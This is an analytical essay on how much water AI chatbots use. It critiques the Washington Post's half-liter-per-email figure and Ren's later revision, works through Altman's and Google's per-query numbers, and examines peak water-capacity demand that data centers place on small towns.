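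The comparison is a little unfair, because the Post's estimate was for the original GPT-4, which was more expensive. But the same author says the price has fallen about sixfold since GPT-4's release, so the email would have cost up to 0.7 cents at the original price. That is still less than the cost of the electricity in the Post's estimate. A company can sell at a loss for a while, but it would be odd for OpenAI to have set a price that didn't cover the electricity, let alone the chips.

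The claim by hauntsaninja that the Post was off by about 1,000 times is harder to defend. It multiplies 175, for the increase in energy per word over the GPT-3 paper, by 6, for the later fall in prices. The 175 assumes that the 4 watt-hours covered a 500-word page, but Li and colleagues applied them to a reply of 150 to 300 words. At that length, the increase is between about 50 and 105 times. The fall in prices is evidence about later models, so it shouldn't be counted as part of an error about GPT-4.

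The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How much energy does ChatGPT use* that even a GPT-4o query with about 200 pages of text attached would need almost 40 watt-hours, less than a third of what the Post gave for an email. It also mentions an older estimate by Alex de Vries of 3 watt-hours per query, which many researchers and journalists had cited since 2023. This much lower figure was already published when Ren made his calculation, although it was for ChatGPT before most people had access to GPT-4.

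If each of the 2.5 billion messages that people sent to ChatGPT every day in mid-2025 had used 519 milliliters, the total would have been about 470 billion liters a year. Li and colleagues, from Ren's own group, used shipments of AI chips to project that all the AI in the world would consume 380 to 600 billion liters in 2027, including power-plant water. ChatGPT alone could not plausibly have used that much two years earlier, so 519 milliliters can't be its average per message, though the figure could still be right for a GPT-4 email.

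### Ren's revision

Ren now calls the figure outdated because models have become more efficient, according to Knowable Magazine's *How Much of a Problem Is AI's Water Use*. He told Sentient that it was the best estimate possible with the information available at the time, but that it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems".

In May 2026, in a friendly email exchange with Masley, Ren also said that an average chatbot prompt now uses about 15 milliliters of water, of which roughly 5 evaporate in the data center and the rest at power plants. That is about a thirty-fifth of the Post's figure but still nearly fifty times Altman's.

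The new numbers describe an average prompt, and Ren's figures, as Masley relayed them, come with no model, length or location. If Ren kept the 2023 paper's factors for electricity, 10 milliliters at power plants corresponds to about 2.7 watt-hours at the servers, and 5 milliliters on site implies a WUE of about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is more than three times the paper's Microsoft average and slightly above its Arizona figure. So the revised estimate seems to assume far less energy than the one for GPT-4, but a data center that evaporates more water per unit of energy. That is plausible according to the paper, since Microsoft's sites use unusually little water and other companies' sites could use several times as much.

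Ren's total of 15 milliliters is also higher than the 6 that EcoLogits now gives for an email and the 5 that Goedecke argued for in an early critique, *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml*. These estimates differ by at most a factor of about three, whereas the disputed figures once differed by a factor of hundreds.

Ren and his critics still disagree about whether the 2024 estimate was wrong from the start or has merely gone out of date. Ren attributes the lower EcoLogits number to "methodological changes and newer data sources", and adds that it is broadly consistent with Google's report that a typical Gemini text request became 33 times more energy-efficient between May 2024 and May 2025. But the drop from 519 milliliters to 6 is a factor of 85. Even if ChatGPT improved as fast as Gemini did, changes in method would have to account for the remaining factor of about 2.6. The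 checks on price and server time suggest a larger error, because they apply to GPT-4 as it ran at the time. The estimate was probably several times too high when the Post printed it, and perhaps dozens of times.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing GPT-4's design. Willison has argued that it should, since the estimate depended heavily on guesses about that design and the company has now retired the model. At a meeting of science writers in November 2025, Ren was asked about the true water footprint of a query and answered "we don't know", according to CASW's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*. He remains more worried than Masley about AI's water use in general, and his later work is about peak demand on local water systems.

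The revision has spread more slowly than the original claim. More than two weeks after Ren's emails to Masley, the technology site BGR published an article by Fadilpasic (2026), *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water Than You Probably Think*.

### Seventeen gallons

Nothing in Ren's work supports the figure of 17 gallons per query that Altman mocked in New Delhi. Seventeen gallons is about 64 liters, roughly 120 times the Post's national figure and 44 times its figure for Washington State, the highest Ren produced.

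At the paper's average of 4.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, which includes water used by power plants, 64 liters would correspond to about 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Each query would occupy one of Masley's 10-kilowatt servers for an hour and a half and use about a dollar's worth of power. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages would then cost OpenAI more than $2 billion a day in electricity and use about 160 billion liters of water a day. Even if only an eighth of that were cooling water, as in the paper, ChatGPT would use 66 billion liters for cooling in little more than three days. According to Knowable Magazine, American data centers used that much for cooling in all of 2023.

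The suspected slip from fluid ounces to gallons would also fit the Post's figure, since 519 milliliters is 17.5 US fluid ounces. Neowin had already printed the half liter for 20 to 50 prompts as "17 oz" in 2023. Writing "gallons" instead would have made the claim 128 times as large. The slip is still a guess, because no known post or article shows it and Altman did not say where he had seen the figure.

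### When a reply could use half a liter

The water side of Ren's calculation has held up much better than the energy side. Masley uses the same formula and mainly objects that the water factors include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. He says this evaporation makes up about half of the off-site figure for the United States and most of it in Washington State. The harshest critic, hauntsaninja, did not check the water factors but accepted them for the sake of argument. Ren was also right that location matters. His sixfold range between Texas and Washington State is wider than the gap between his revised figure and EcoLogits's, even if hydropower accounts for much of that range.

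By the same factors, a half-liter bottle of water corresponds to about 120 watt-hours at the servers, at the American average. An ordinary email uses far less, but the longest jobs might use that much. On Epoch AI's estimate, a query with 200 pages attached would use about 170 milliliters, so three of them would use a bottle. Even hauntsaninja notes that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, need more energy per reply than the models the Post was writing about. People now give ChatGPT tasks that run for hours, and for those half a liter may be too low.

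## The case that peak local demand matters more than the average query

Ren's recent work has shifted from the bottle estimate to peak demand. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li et al., March 2026), he and three colleagues estimated how much new capacity American water systems would need to supply data centers on the hottest days of the year. They accept that data centers' annual water use is fairly modest, but argue that the annual total hides peak demand that many communities can't meet.

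Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, reviewed 31 studies and found only one that quantified the peak water supply capacity data centers need.

Han and colleagues count only the water used at data centers, not the water used to generate their electricity. Nearly all large American data centers get their water from public water systems, while power plants mostly use water that hasn't been treated for drinking.

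### Two differences from other customers

Data centers consume about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, while other customers of public water systems consume about 12 percent on average. Homes consume 5 to 15 percent, offices about 10 percent and factories about 20 percent. Data centers therefore account for a much larger share of a region's water consumption than of its withdrawals. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026), data centers in the Washington, DC, area withdraw about 1 percent of the water but account for 9 percent of the consumption, and up to 12 percent in summer.

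Utilities have to build pipes for the day of highest use, whether or not the water evaporates afterwards. The peaking factor is that day's use divided by the average day's. Most of a utility's customers together have a peaking factor of 1.5 to 2.5, while a data center's depends on how it sheds heat. Sites with cooling towers, which evaporate water for much of the year, have a factor of about 2.2, judging by data from Phoenix and from The Dalles in Oregon. Sites that use dry cooling most of the time and add evaporation only in hot weather have much higher factors. At one such site in West Des Moines, Iowa, the busiest month's use was 4.3 times the average month's. Han and colleagues multiply this by 1.5, the minimum that regulators commonly use to convert a monthly peak to a daily one, and get about 6.5. In one Virginia utility's area, the data centers together reached a measured factor of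 10 in 2024.

In 2022, the Iowa utility announced that it would consider new data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak water use. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), a set of slides prepared for Vermont legislators, describes a data center that was the largest water user in a city of about 70,000 people in 2025.

A high peaking factor does not necessarily mean a large peak, since the factor also rises when the average falls. The sites with the highest factors often save the most water over a year, but they save less at the peak. By Han and colleagues' estimates, a site with cooling towers and 100 megawatts of computing equipment uses an average of 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour and needs about 2.5 million gallons of daily capacity from the town's water system. A site of the same size that uses dry cooling, with evaporation in hot weather, averages about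 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, almost 90 percent less, but still needs about 1 million gallons of daily capacity, only 60 percent less.

Suppose a site uses 200,000 gallons on an average day and has a peaking factor of 6. On its highest day it draws 1.2 million gallons, and the utility has to keep that much capacity ready all year. The peak can't be worked out from the annual total of 73 million gallons, because a customer with the same total and perfectly steady use would need only a sixth of the capacity.

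Seventy-three million gallons is also close to the 77 million that Altman's figure implies for a year of ChatGPT queries worldwide. If one town supplied all of that water, with the same peaking factor, it would need nearly 1.3 million gallons of daily capacity, even though each query used only a third of a milliliter. No town supplies all of it, because ChatGPT runs at many sites and some of Altman's figure may be power-plant water. But the data centers that run ChatGPT also do other work, and a town has to supply water for all of the work done in its data center.

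Masanet notes that data centers can store water, or water they have already chilled, and draw on it when the utility is under strain. Han and colleagues agree that storage tanks help with peaks lasting hours, but think they are much less useful in a heat wave that lasts for weeks. To take only 600,000 gallons a day from the utility during ten days of peak demand, the site in the example would need a tank of 6 million gallons, or 18 million for a month. Han and colleagues suggest combining tanks with software that moves some of the computing to other regions on the worst days. Akinade and colleagues point out that a town's own reservoir doesn't solve the problem, because the treatment plant and pipes still limit how much water the town can deliver in a day.

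### How much spare capacity towns have

The US Environmental Protection Agency last surveyed the capacity of water systems nationwide in 2006. Han and colleagues use the gap between how much water treatment plants could produce and how much they produced on their peak day.

| People served | Average spare capacity, million gallons a day |
|---|---|
| 3,301 to 10,000 | 0.68 |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 0.84 |
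| 50,001 to 100,000 | 2.48 |
| 100,001 to 500,000 | 3.86 |
| Over 500,000 | 9.41 |

The example site's 1.2 million gallons would be too much for the average system serving up to 50,000 people and would take about half the spare capacity of the average system in the next larger size group. These averages may overstate the typical town's spare capacity, since a few systems with a large surplus raise them. Han and colleagues put the median surplus for all systems serving more than 10,000 people at only 0.2 million gallons. That figure is unreliable because they subtracted one median from another, which doesn't generally give the median surplus.

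The survey is also twenty years old, though Han and colleagues think little has changed because utilities usually expand in small steps as their populations grow. More recent evidence is patchy but consistent with that view. More than half of California's urban water suppliers reported no annual surplus in 2025, and Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000, had 0.65 million gallons a day in reserve for new large users in March 2026. Utilities can't offer all of their nominal spare capacity to new users, because they keep some for fighting fires and may have already promised some to others.

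Peak demand from data centers strains large water systems much less. Akinade and colleagues compared the water that data centers consume on their peak day with the local utility's total capacity. The share ranged from 0.2 percent in Henderson, Nevada, to 134 percent in Lebanon, Indiana, where the utility is expanding to serve a site that advertises a closed loop. Northern Virginia has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, yet its share was only about 1.9 percent, because three large utilities serve the region.

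Ren also co-authored this study, so it isn't an independent check on the first one. Six of its ten peaking factors are default values, and the one for Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, comes from another company's site in West Des Moines. The measure also probably understates the burden, since it counts only the water that evaporates and compares it with a utility's total capacity, including what other customers already use. Still, errors in the peaking factors could hardly produce a range this wide. Most of the variation comes from the size of the utility relative to the data center, so peak demand is mainly a problem for small and medium-sized towns.

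### Georgia and Wisconsin

Masley conceded that data centers seem to have contributed to higher water costs in Newton County, Georgia. In 2025 a new data center project there asked for about 6 million gallons a day, more than the county's existing system could supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the local water authority told the New York Times. Akinade and colleagues list the project as blocked. Unless the county finds outside money for new infrastructure, it expects water rates to rise 33 percent over two years, compared with about 2 percent in a normal year.

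The rate increase is weaker evidence than the refusal because it pays for growth in general, including other industries, and these figures don't show how much of it is due to data centers. The refusal shows the limit directly, since Newton County couldn't provide six million gallons a day, an amount that is negligible nationally.

OpenAI announced a site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, with Oracle and the developer Vantage. Vantage asked for 1.2 million gallons of daily water capacity, the same as in the example above, from a town that had less than 2 million left. The request reportedly led to more than $100 million of water infrastructure upgrades, at Vantage's expense.

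Early press reports said the water was for cooling, but Vantage later told state regulators it was for fighting fires. If that is right, the case isn't evidence about cooling on hot days. Han and colleagues also leave fire water out of their calculations. The case does show that a site can need a large connection for water it may almost never use.

Microsoft's AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a clearer example. Microsoft plans to use about 23,000 gallons there on an average day and up to 700,000 on the peak day, a peaking factor of 30. Because Wisconsin is cool, the site needs water for cooling at most 480 hours a year, and only for its non-AI servers. Its annual total is about 8.4 million gallons, only a quarter more than the large office building in Virginia's audit. Altman's comparison of a modern data center with an office therefore works quite well here for annual use,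 but badly for the peak day. An office with the same annual use as the one in Virginia and an ordinary peaking factor of 2 would draw about 37,000 gallons on its peak day, roughly a nineteenth of what Microsoft's site may need.

Storage may also work best at this kind of site. A 4-million-gallon tank would hold almost half of the year's supply, so the data centers with the most extreme peaking factors may be the easiest to fix.

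Developers often offer to pay for the new capacity, as in Port Washington. Amazon has pledged up to $400 million for public water infrastructure near its planned data centers in Louisiana. In Botetourt County, Virginia, Google is expected to cover about $300 million of work for a site that could eventually draw 8 million gallons a day. That is reportedly 30 times as much as the area's largest current user, a beverage company. These sums are small for the AI industry, though large for a water utility.

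A data center's payments can protect residents from higher bills, but only if its contract covers capacity as well as water. A data center with a peaking factor of 6 that paid only by the gallon would, on average, buy a sixth of the water the utility had built capacity to supply it. Masley's argument that a big new customer helps pay for the treatment plant therefore depends on whether the contract charges for capacity.

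Utilities also can't always buy more water, or get it soon. Ren told Danelski, who covered the study for the University of California, Riverside, that "money can't buy more snowpack." Finding a new source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more. According to an official agreement on the Botetourt County site, expanding its supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would leave less for the rest of the region and hold back other development until the utility finds a new source.

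Dry cooling avoids this peak water demand but usually uses more electricity on the same hot afternoons. Han and colleagues therefore object to counting dry-cooled sites as having no water demand. They argue that many of these sites have "unmet" demand, because they would have used water if the utility could have supplied it.

Han and colleagues give the example of Loudoun Water in Northern Virginia, whose data centers mostly use dry cooling and drew 10.9 million gallons on their peak day in 2024. They estimate that these data centers would need 20 to 50 million gallons if they all switched to evaporative cooling, while the utility had less than 30 million to spare in 2022. But this argument is more about the power grid than about water, because a data center that chose dry cooling when water was short has solved the problem for a town worried about its water supply capacity.

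### The projection to 2030

Han and colleagues based their estimate of the national need on how much electricity data centers' computing equipment will use. They took growth rates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which expects data centers' total electricity use to rise by 13 to 27 percent a year through 2028, and extended them to 2030. They then calculated liters of water per kilowatt-hour from the 2024 reports of 12 companies. Five run their own very large data centers, account for about 86 percent of that part of the industry, and averaged 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour. The other seven rent data center space to customers, account for about 22 percent of the rental business, and averaged 0.65. Where a company didn't publish American figures, Han and colleagues estimated them. They assumed that small server rooms use no water for cooling.

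From energy and water intensity they calculated the water consumed, and converted it to water withdrawn. For the high-growth case, this comes to an average of 402 million gallons a day in 2030, up from 79 million in 2024. Han and colleagues multiply both numbers by a peaking factor of 4.5 and subtract:

402 × 4.5 − 79 × 4.5 ≈ 1,450 million gallons a day

Their unrounded result is 1,451. They valued this capacity at $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day, based on 17 water projects.

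| Water per kilowatt-hour after 2024 | New capacity by 2030, million gallons a day | Value of that capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 697 to 1,451 | $7 billion to $58 billion |
| Falls 5 percent a year | 431 to 972 | $4 billion to $39 billion |
| Falls 10 percent a year | 227 to 604 | $2 billion to $24 billion |

The lower capacity in each row assumes slow growth in computing, and the higher one assumes fast growth. The dollar ranges also reflect uncertainty about construction costs. They cover all the capacity that data centers would need, some of which utilities may already have, so they aren't a forecast of new spending.

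The annual totals look much less alarming. If water intensity stays the same, data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, or 0.6 to 1.1 percent of what American public water systems withdraw. Their share of those systems' consumption will be higher, at 4 to 7 percent, because so much of the water evaporates. Farms and power plants dominate the country's water use, and public supply is only a small part of it. Even in the fast-growth case, data centers will account for about a quarter of 1 percent of national freshwater consumption, the total that Masley uses. Masley and Ren can therefore both be right about the numbers and still disagree about how much they matter.

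Han and colleagues compare the new capacity with New York City's water supply, which averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. The comparison is uneven because it sets data centers' peak needs against the city's average use. Data centers' average demand is projected to grow by 155 to 323 million gallons a day by 2030, or about a sixth to a third of New York's average. Han and colleagues do say that the combined new capacity could not supply the city on the city's peak days, and that data centers in different regions won't all peak on the same day.

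The table shows that the growth rate and the water intensity greatly affect the result. Using Berkeley Lab's modeled water intensity instead of the company reports has a smaller effect, giving a range of 582 to 1,262 million gallons a day. The peaking factor deserves more suspicion, because the result is directly proportional to it and operators rarely publish the data. Han and colleagues started from estimates of 3.5 to 3.7 for Northern Virginia as a whole and added 25 percent for the margin that data centers reserve. They call the resulting 4.5 conservative, since many new sites plan for 6 to 8 or more.

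That is true of new sites with dry cooling and occasional evaporation, but those sites use little water per kilowatt-hour. The average intensity in the projection comes largely from sites that evaporate water for much of the year. One operator, which uses evaporative cooling at most of its sites, accounts for almost three quarters of the five biggest companies' water consumption. Han and colleagues themselves use a planning factor of 2.5 for cooling towers. Applying that factor to the whole industry would cut the top row of the table to between about 390 and 810 million gallons a day.

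The bottom row may have the opposite problem. It assumes that water use per kilowatt-hour falls by almost half while the peaking factor stays at 4.5. If companies save the water by replacing cooling towers with dry cooling supplemented by evaporation in hot weather, the peaking factor will rise, and the need for capacity will fall by less than the table shows. If they stop evaporating water, the need for capacity will fall by more. So the true range is probably narrower than the table's for any given rate of growth, and it depends on which kind of cooling companies build. Even the low estimates amount to hundreds of large requests like Port Washington's.

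### What Han and colleagues recommend

Han and colleagues mainly propose that data centers be "Pipe Neutral," adding as much water capacity as they take. Many technology companies already promise to return more water to nature than they consume, for example by restoring wetlands. Such projects may help a river over a year, but they don't help a treatment plant meet peak demand in August. To measure progress, Han's team proposes a score calculated by subtracting the capacity a data center takes from the capacity it adds, then dividing the result by the capacity the community has available. If the example site took 1.2 million gallons a day from a town with 0.84 million to spare and added nothing, it would score about −1.4. A score below −1 means the town can't supply the site.

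They also want data centers and utilities to plan water and power together. A site with both kinds of cooling could evaporate water when the grid is short of power and switch to dry cooling when the town is short of water. But Akinade and colleagues stress that in hot places both shortages tend to come at once. Han and colleagues suggest running dry cooling on surplus solar power at midday, which would help for part of the day.

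Others prefer to leave the solution to local planners. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes national water rules on the grounds that Arizona and Pennsylvania have completely different problems, though it accepts that large users need a new kind of oversight. *Cooling the Cloud*, from the water utilities' association AWWA, takes the fairly optimistic view that utilities can reduce the risks if they start planning with developers early.

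Early planning requires knowing the peak, but most operators publish only an annual total, often for the whole company. Han and colleagues recommend that operators report peak use for each site, along with a peak WUE, which is the highest daily ratio of water consumed to computing energy. For a site with steady computing work, peak WUE equals annual WUE times the peaking factor. A data center with a low annual WUE of 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour and a peaking factor of 6.5 would report about 1 liter per kilowatt-hour for its worst day.

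## How much water a query uses when estimates share one basis

Peak WUE would help a town decide whether it can supply a data center, but Altman's remark in New Delhi was about single queries. Figures published in 2025 and 2026 range from about a quarter of a milliliter to 45 milliliters per query. Much of the spread comes from counting different kinds of water, and some of the rest from looking at different kinds of query.

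Three AI companies have given figures. Altman's figure for OpenAI is 0.32 milliliters. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the median Gemini text prompt at 0.26 milliliters. The French company Mistral reported 45 milliliters for a 400-token reply (roughly 320 words) from its assistant, Le Chat. Outside the companies, Ren's May 2026 estimate is 15 milliliters, and a 2026 United Nations report gives about 29, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*.

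| Source and date | Model | Query | Energy | Direct water | Indirect water | Left out or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | ChatGPT, version not named | Average query | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 mL, if all of it is direct | Not stated | What either number covers |
| Elsworth and colleagues, data from May 2025 | Gemini | Median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | Not counted | Power plants, chip making, training |
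| Mistral, July 2025 | Mistral Large 2 | 400-token reply | Not given | Part of 45 mL | Part of 45 mL | The split between kinds of water |
| Ren, May 2026 | Average chatbot | Average prompt | About 2.7 Wh, implied | 5 mL | 10 mL | Model, length and location |
| UN report, 2026 | Not named | Text prompt | Not given | Part of 29 mL | Probably part of 29 mL | The split between kinds of water |

The company figures all describe models from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Google's sustainability website still relied on the May 2025 measurement, and in November Mukherjee (2026) explained the same number to TechRadar readers in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

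### How Google measured a prompt

Google published its method in more detail than the others. Elsworth and colleagues listed every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that only classify a prompt, rank possible answers or choose which larger model handles it. They then identified the machines that run each model and measured electricity use at those machines' power supplies. Each machine consists of a set of AI chips and a host computer, whose ordinary processors and memory supply the chips with work.

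They also counted the idle machines that Google keeps running for traffic surges and breakdowns. They added the data center's overhead using PUE, which averages 1.09 across Google's sites. Then they divided the total for a day or longer by the number of prompts in that time. Of the resulting 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, the AI chips accounted for 0.14, the host computers 0.06, the idle machines 0.02 and the overhead 0.02.

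These choices made the figure larger. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the busy chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers, they got 0.10 watt-hours. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), the company's own summary, gives 0.12 milliliters of water for this narrower count and calls it "an optimistic scenario at best". Many outside tests count only about this much. Their results also depend heavily on method. Two such tests of the same open model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) got about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour.

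To get from energy to water, Elsworth and colleagues took out the overhead, since WUE is liters per unit of IT energy, and multiplied by Google's average WUE for the previous year:

(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 L/kWh ≈ 0.25 mL

The published 0.26 figure presumably comes from unrounded inputs. The 1.15 figure covers only the fresh water Google consumes, which is 80 percent of what it withdraws, so Google would withdraw about 0.33 milliliters per prompt. The 1.15 figure is also an average over many sites, and Vahdat and Dean warn that the result doesn't represent every prompt.

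To find the median, Elsworth and colleagues worked out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted up through the prompts to the halfway point. The published figure is the average for the model that served the halfway prompt, not a measurement of that prompt. If 60 percent of prompts went to a small model that averages 0.24 watt-hours and the rest to larger ones that average 5, the median would be 0.24 and the mean about 2.1. Google has not published the mean, so multiplying 0.26 milliliters by the number of Gemini prompts would not give a reliable total.

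Such a median can also change suddenly when a company moves most of its users to a smaller model. The median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to busier machines. The 33-fold fall implies that the median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 watt-hours and between 8 and 9 milliliters of cooling water. That is twice the energy that Li and colleagues assumed for GPT-3, so their estimate of 10 to 50 replies per bottle of water looks reasonable for its time. But 8 watt-hours is still far below the 140 watt-hours behind the Washington Post's figure for an email.

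### The objections, and Google's reply

Critics mainly objected that Google's estimate left out the water used by power plants. In *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, Calma reports that Ren told The Verge Google was "just hiding the critical information". Alex de Vries-Gao, whose estimate of 3 watt-hours per query had circulated since 2023, told her that readers see only "the tip of the iceberg".

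In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley complains that Calma's article didn't say how much water a query uses in total. He calculated 1.62 milliliters, or 32 drops, using Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure of 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour for the power plants that supply American data centers. He had rounded Google's energy figure up to 0.3 watt-hours. Using 0.24 instead gives about 1.3 milliliters, and also using Li and colleagues' lower figure of 3.142 liters per kilowatt-hour gives 1.0. Google's published figure therefore leaves out roughly three quarters of the water.

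Ren also objected to a comparison in Google's paper. Elsworth and colleagues describe 0.26 milliliters as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50, which, unlike Google's figure, include water used by power plants. Masley agrees with Ren and adds that 50 was the top of Ren's range, not his average. Google's direct water use is about an eighth of the American average that Li and colleagues gave for GPT-3, and its total, including power plants, is between a thirteenth and a seventeenth of theirs. Both differences are large, but closer to one order of magnitude than two.

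Both critics faulted the paper for setting a median beside averages from earlier work, and Ren wanted to know how many words or tokens the median prompt contained. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, also found that the paper did not precisely define a prompt. Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, criticized the paper for describing a single query despite having "scale" in its title.

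Google spokesperson Mara Harris told Calma that the company was open to submitting the paper for peer review. Google declined to answer Calma's other questions on the record. In the paper, Elsworth and colleagues do answer two of the objections. They define their water figure at the outset as water for cooling data centers, and they chose the median because a few very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, would distort a mean.

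Masley thinks Google wasn't being deceptive because its definition is clear, which seems right for the paper. Vahdat and Dean are harder to defend, because they call the same numbers "the most complete view of AI's overall footprint" without adding that the numbers leave out most of the water. A median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but a reader who wants the total for all prompts needs the mean.

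### One query, worked through

The estimates become easier to compare when they all go through the same formula. Take a short query that uses 0.30 watt-hours at the servers, in a data center with a PUE of 1.1 and a WUE of 1.0, on a grid with an EWIF of 3. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, but they are close to the published ones. Watt-hours times liters per kilowatt-hour gives milliliters:

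direct: 0.30 × 1.0 = 0.30 mL

indirect: 0.30 × 1.1 × 3 = 0.99 mL

The total is 1.29 milliliters. Now suppose the operator switches to dry cooling, so that WUE falls to zero and the extra fans and chillers raise PUE to 1.2:

direct: 0.30 × 0 = 0 mL

indirect: 0.30 × 1.2 × 3 = 1.08 mL

Ending evaporation at the data center cuts the query's total water use by only 16 percent. The change saves 1.0 liter per kilowatt-hour on site but adds 0.3 liters at power plants. A site that had been evaporating less than 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour would increase its total water use by making the same change.

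A larger rise in PUE would also cancel the saving, with the break-even point in this example at a PUE of about 1.43. That would be very high for a yearly average at a modern site, though dry cooling can use a lot of electricity on hot days. Han and colleagues cite plans for new data centers in Louisiana where evaporative cooling is expected to cut electricity demand at the summer peak by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling.

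One real site is much like the dry-cooled one. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the resources that went into Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Most of the work ran on a Texas cluster with a PUE of 1.2, no water use for cooling, and an EWIF of 1.29, according to the data center's operator and its electric utility. The project still consumed about 15.9 million liters of water, nearly all of it at power plants. About a sixth of that total comes from work on a different computer, Frontier, to which Morrison and colleagues seem to have applied the Texas factors, so the figure of zero water for cooling is well supported only for the Texas cluster. With the Texas factors, the illustrative query would use 0.46 milliliters, all of it indirect.

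### What Mistral's figure adds

Mistral's 45 milliliters comes from a life-cycle assessment, a study that follows a product from the manufacture of its equipment to disposal. Elsworth and colleagues report that Mistral worked with the French environmental agency ADEME and the consulting firm Carbone 4, and that the assessment was peer reviewed. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Mistral's figure counts both direct and indirect water, whereas Google's counts only water used on site. Mistral is therefore the only one of the companies that clearly included the water used by power plants.

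That explains only part of the gap. Adding the water used by power plants raises Google's figure to 1.0 to 1.3 milliliters, and Mistral's is still 35 to 45 times higher. At the illustrative query's rate of 4.3 milliliters per watt-hour used by the servers, 45 milliliters would take more than 10 watt-hours. For comparison, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) puts a 500-token reply at 0.42 watt-hours. Mistral's service may have been much less efficient than Google's, whose median query used around 8 watt-hours in 2024. Water used to make the chips may also account for some of the difference. Without an energy figure or a breakdown of the water for Mistral, we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

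Training probably doesn't explain the difference. *Google study directly measures electricity water use and greenhouse emissions* notes that Mistral's study included training and Google's did not, but Elsworth and colleagues describe the 45 milliliters as a marginal impact, which normally means the extra water for one more reply.

It is uncertain how much training would add to each query. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* cites 7,200 megawatt-hours for training GPT-4. At 0.3 watt-hours each, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries in mid-2025 used that much electricity in about ten days. Spread over a year of queries, the training would add less than 3 percent to each. But Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 82 percent of the computing for Olmo 3, about four and a half times as much as the final training runs. If GPT-4's development followed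 the same pattern, including that work would raise the increase to nearly 15 percent. The UN report's figure of about 600 million liters for training a model like GPT-4 would add much more, around 0.7 milliliters per query over a year.

The UN's figure of 29 milliliters per prompt is probably based on old energy data. The UN's report projects that data centers will use 9.3 trillion liters of water in 2030. Dividing that by the roughly 945 terawatt-hours of electricity that the International Energy Agency expects them to use that year gives almost 10 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 29 milliliters corresponds to 3 watt-hours, which is de Vries-Gao's estimate from 2023. This is an inference from two round numbers, but if it is right, the UN's figure also assumes a water intensity more than twice the one used here.

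### What Altman's two numbers imply

Dividing Altman's June 2025 water figure by his electricity figure gives the water intensity he was assuming:

0.32 mL ÷ 0.34 Wh ≈ 0.95 L/kWh

If a service had stopped using evaporative cooling and its owner counted only on-site water, its water use per kilowatt-hour should be close to zero. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives a low figure of 0.07 liters per kilowatt-hour for the French supercomputer Jean Zay, which still evaporates about 1.5 million liters of water a year. Altman's ratio is more than 13 times Jean Zay's.

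The simplest interpretation is that the data centers running ChatGPT were still evaporating water in mid-2025. A WUE of 0.95 would be unremarkable, since it lies between Google's 1.15 and the average of 0.55 that Han and colleagues calculated for five of the largest operators. It would also be consistent with Altman's February 2026 remark if the change he described happened in the intervening eight months.

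Another possibility is that OpenAI counted some of the water used at power plants, though it is unlikely to have counted all of it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, uses a typical range of 1.8 to 4.0 liters per kilowatt-hour for direct and indirect water together, which would put Altman's query at 0.6 to 1.4 milliliters. Even the Texas cluster, which uses no cooling water, comes to 1.29 liters per kilowatt-hour. A complete count could be as low as 0.95 liters per kilowatt-hour only if the data centers used almost no water and got their power from a mix of sources that needs unusually little, such as one with a lot of wind and solar. Altman presented his almond comparison as a complete count. If he was still using the 2025 figure, as the arithmetic suggests, a full count would probably have been two to four times higher.

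Or OpenAI may have multiplied 0.34 watt-hours by the industry's average water use per watt-hour. In that case, the water figure contains no information about the data centers ChatGPT uses, including how they are cooled.

Altman has not said which reading is correct. If the first is, ChatGPT's data centers were still using evaporative cooling when he published the numbers. Under the other two, they may or may not have been, though under the second he must have counted water that he left out of his later remark.

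The same division helps explain Altman's disagreement with Ren. Ren's figure of 15 milliliters is about 47 times Altman's. It reflects energy use about 8 times higher (2.7 watt-hours against 0.34) and water intensity about 6 times higher (5.6 liters per kilowatt-hour against 0.95). Most of the difference in water intensity would disappear if both men counted the water used by power plants. The difference in energy would remain, and it depends partly on what people ask chatbots to do.

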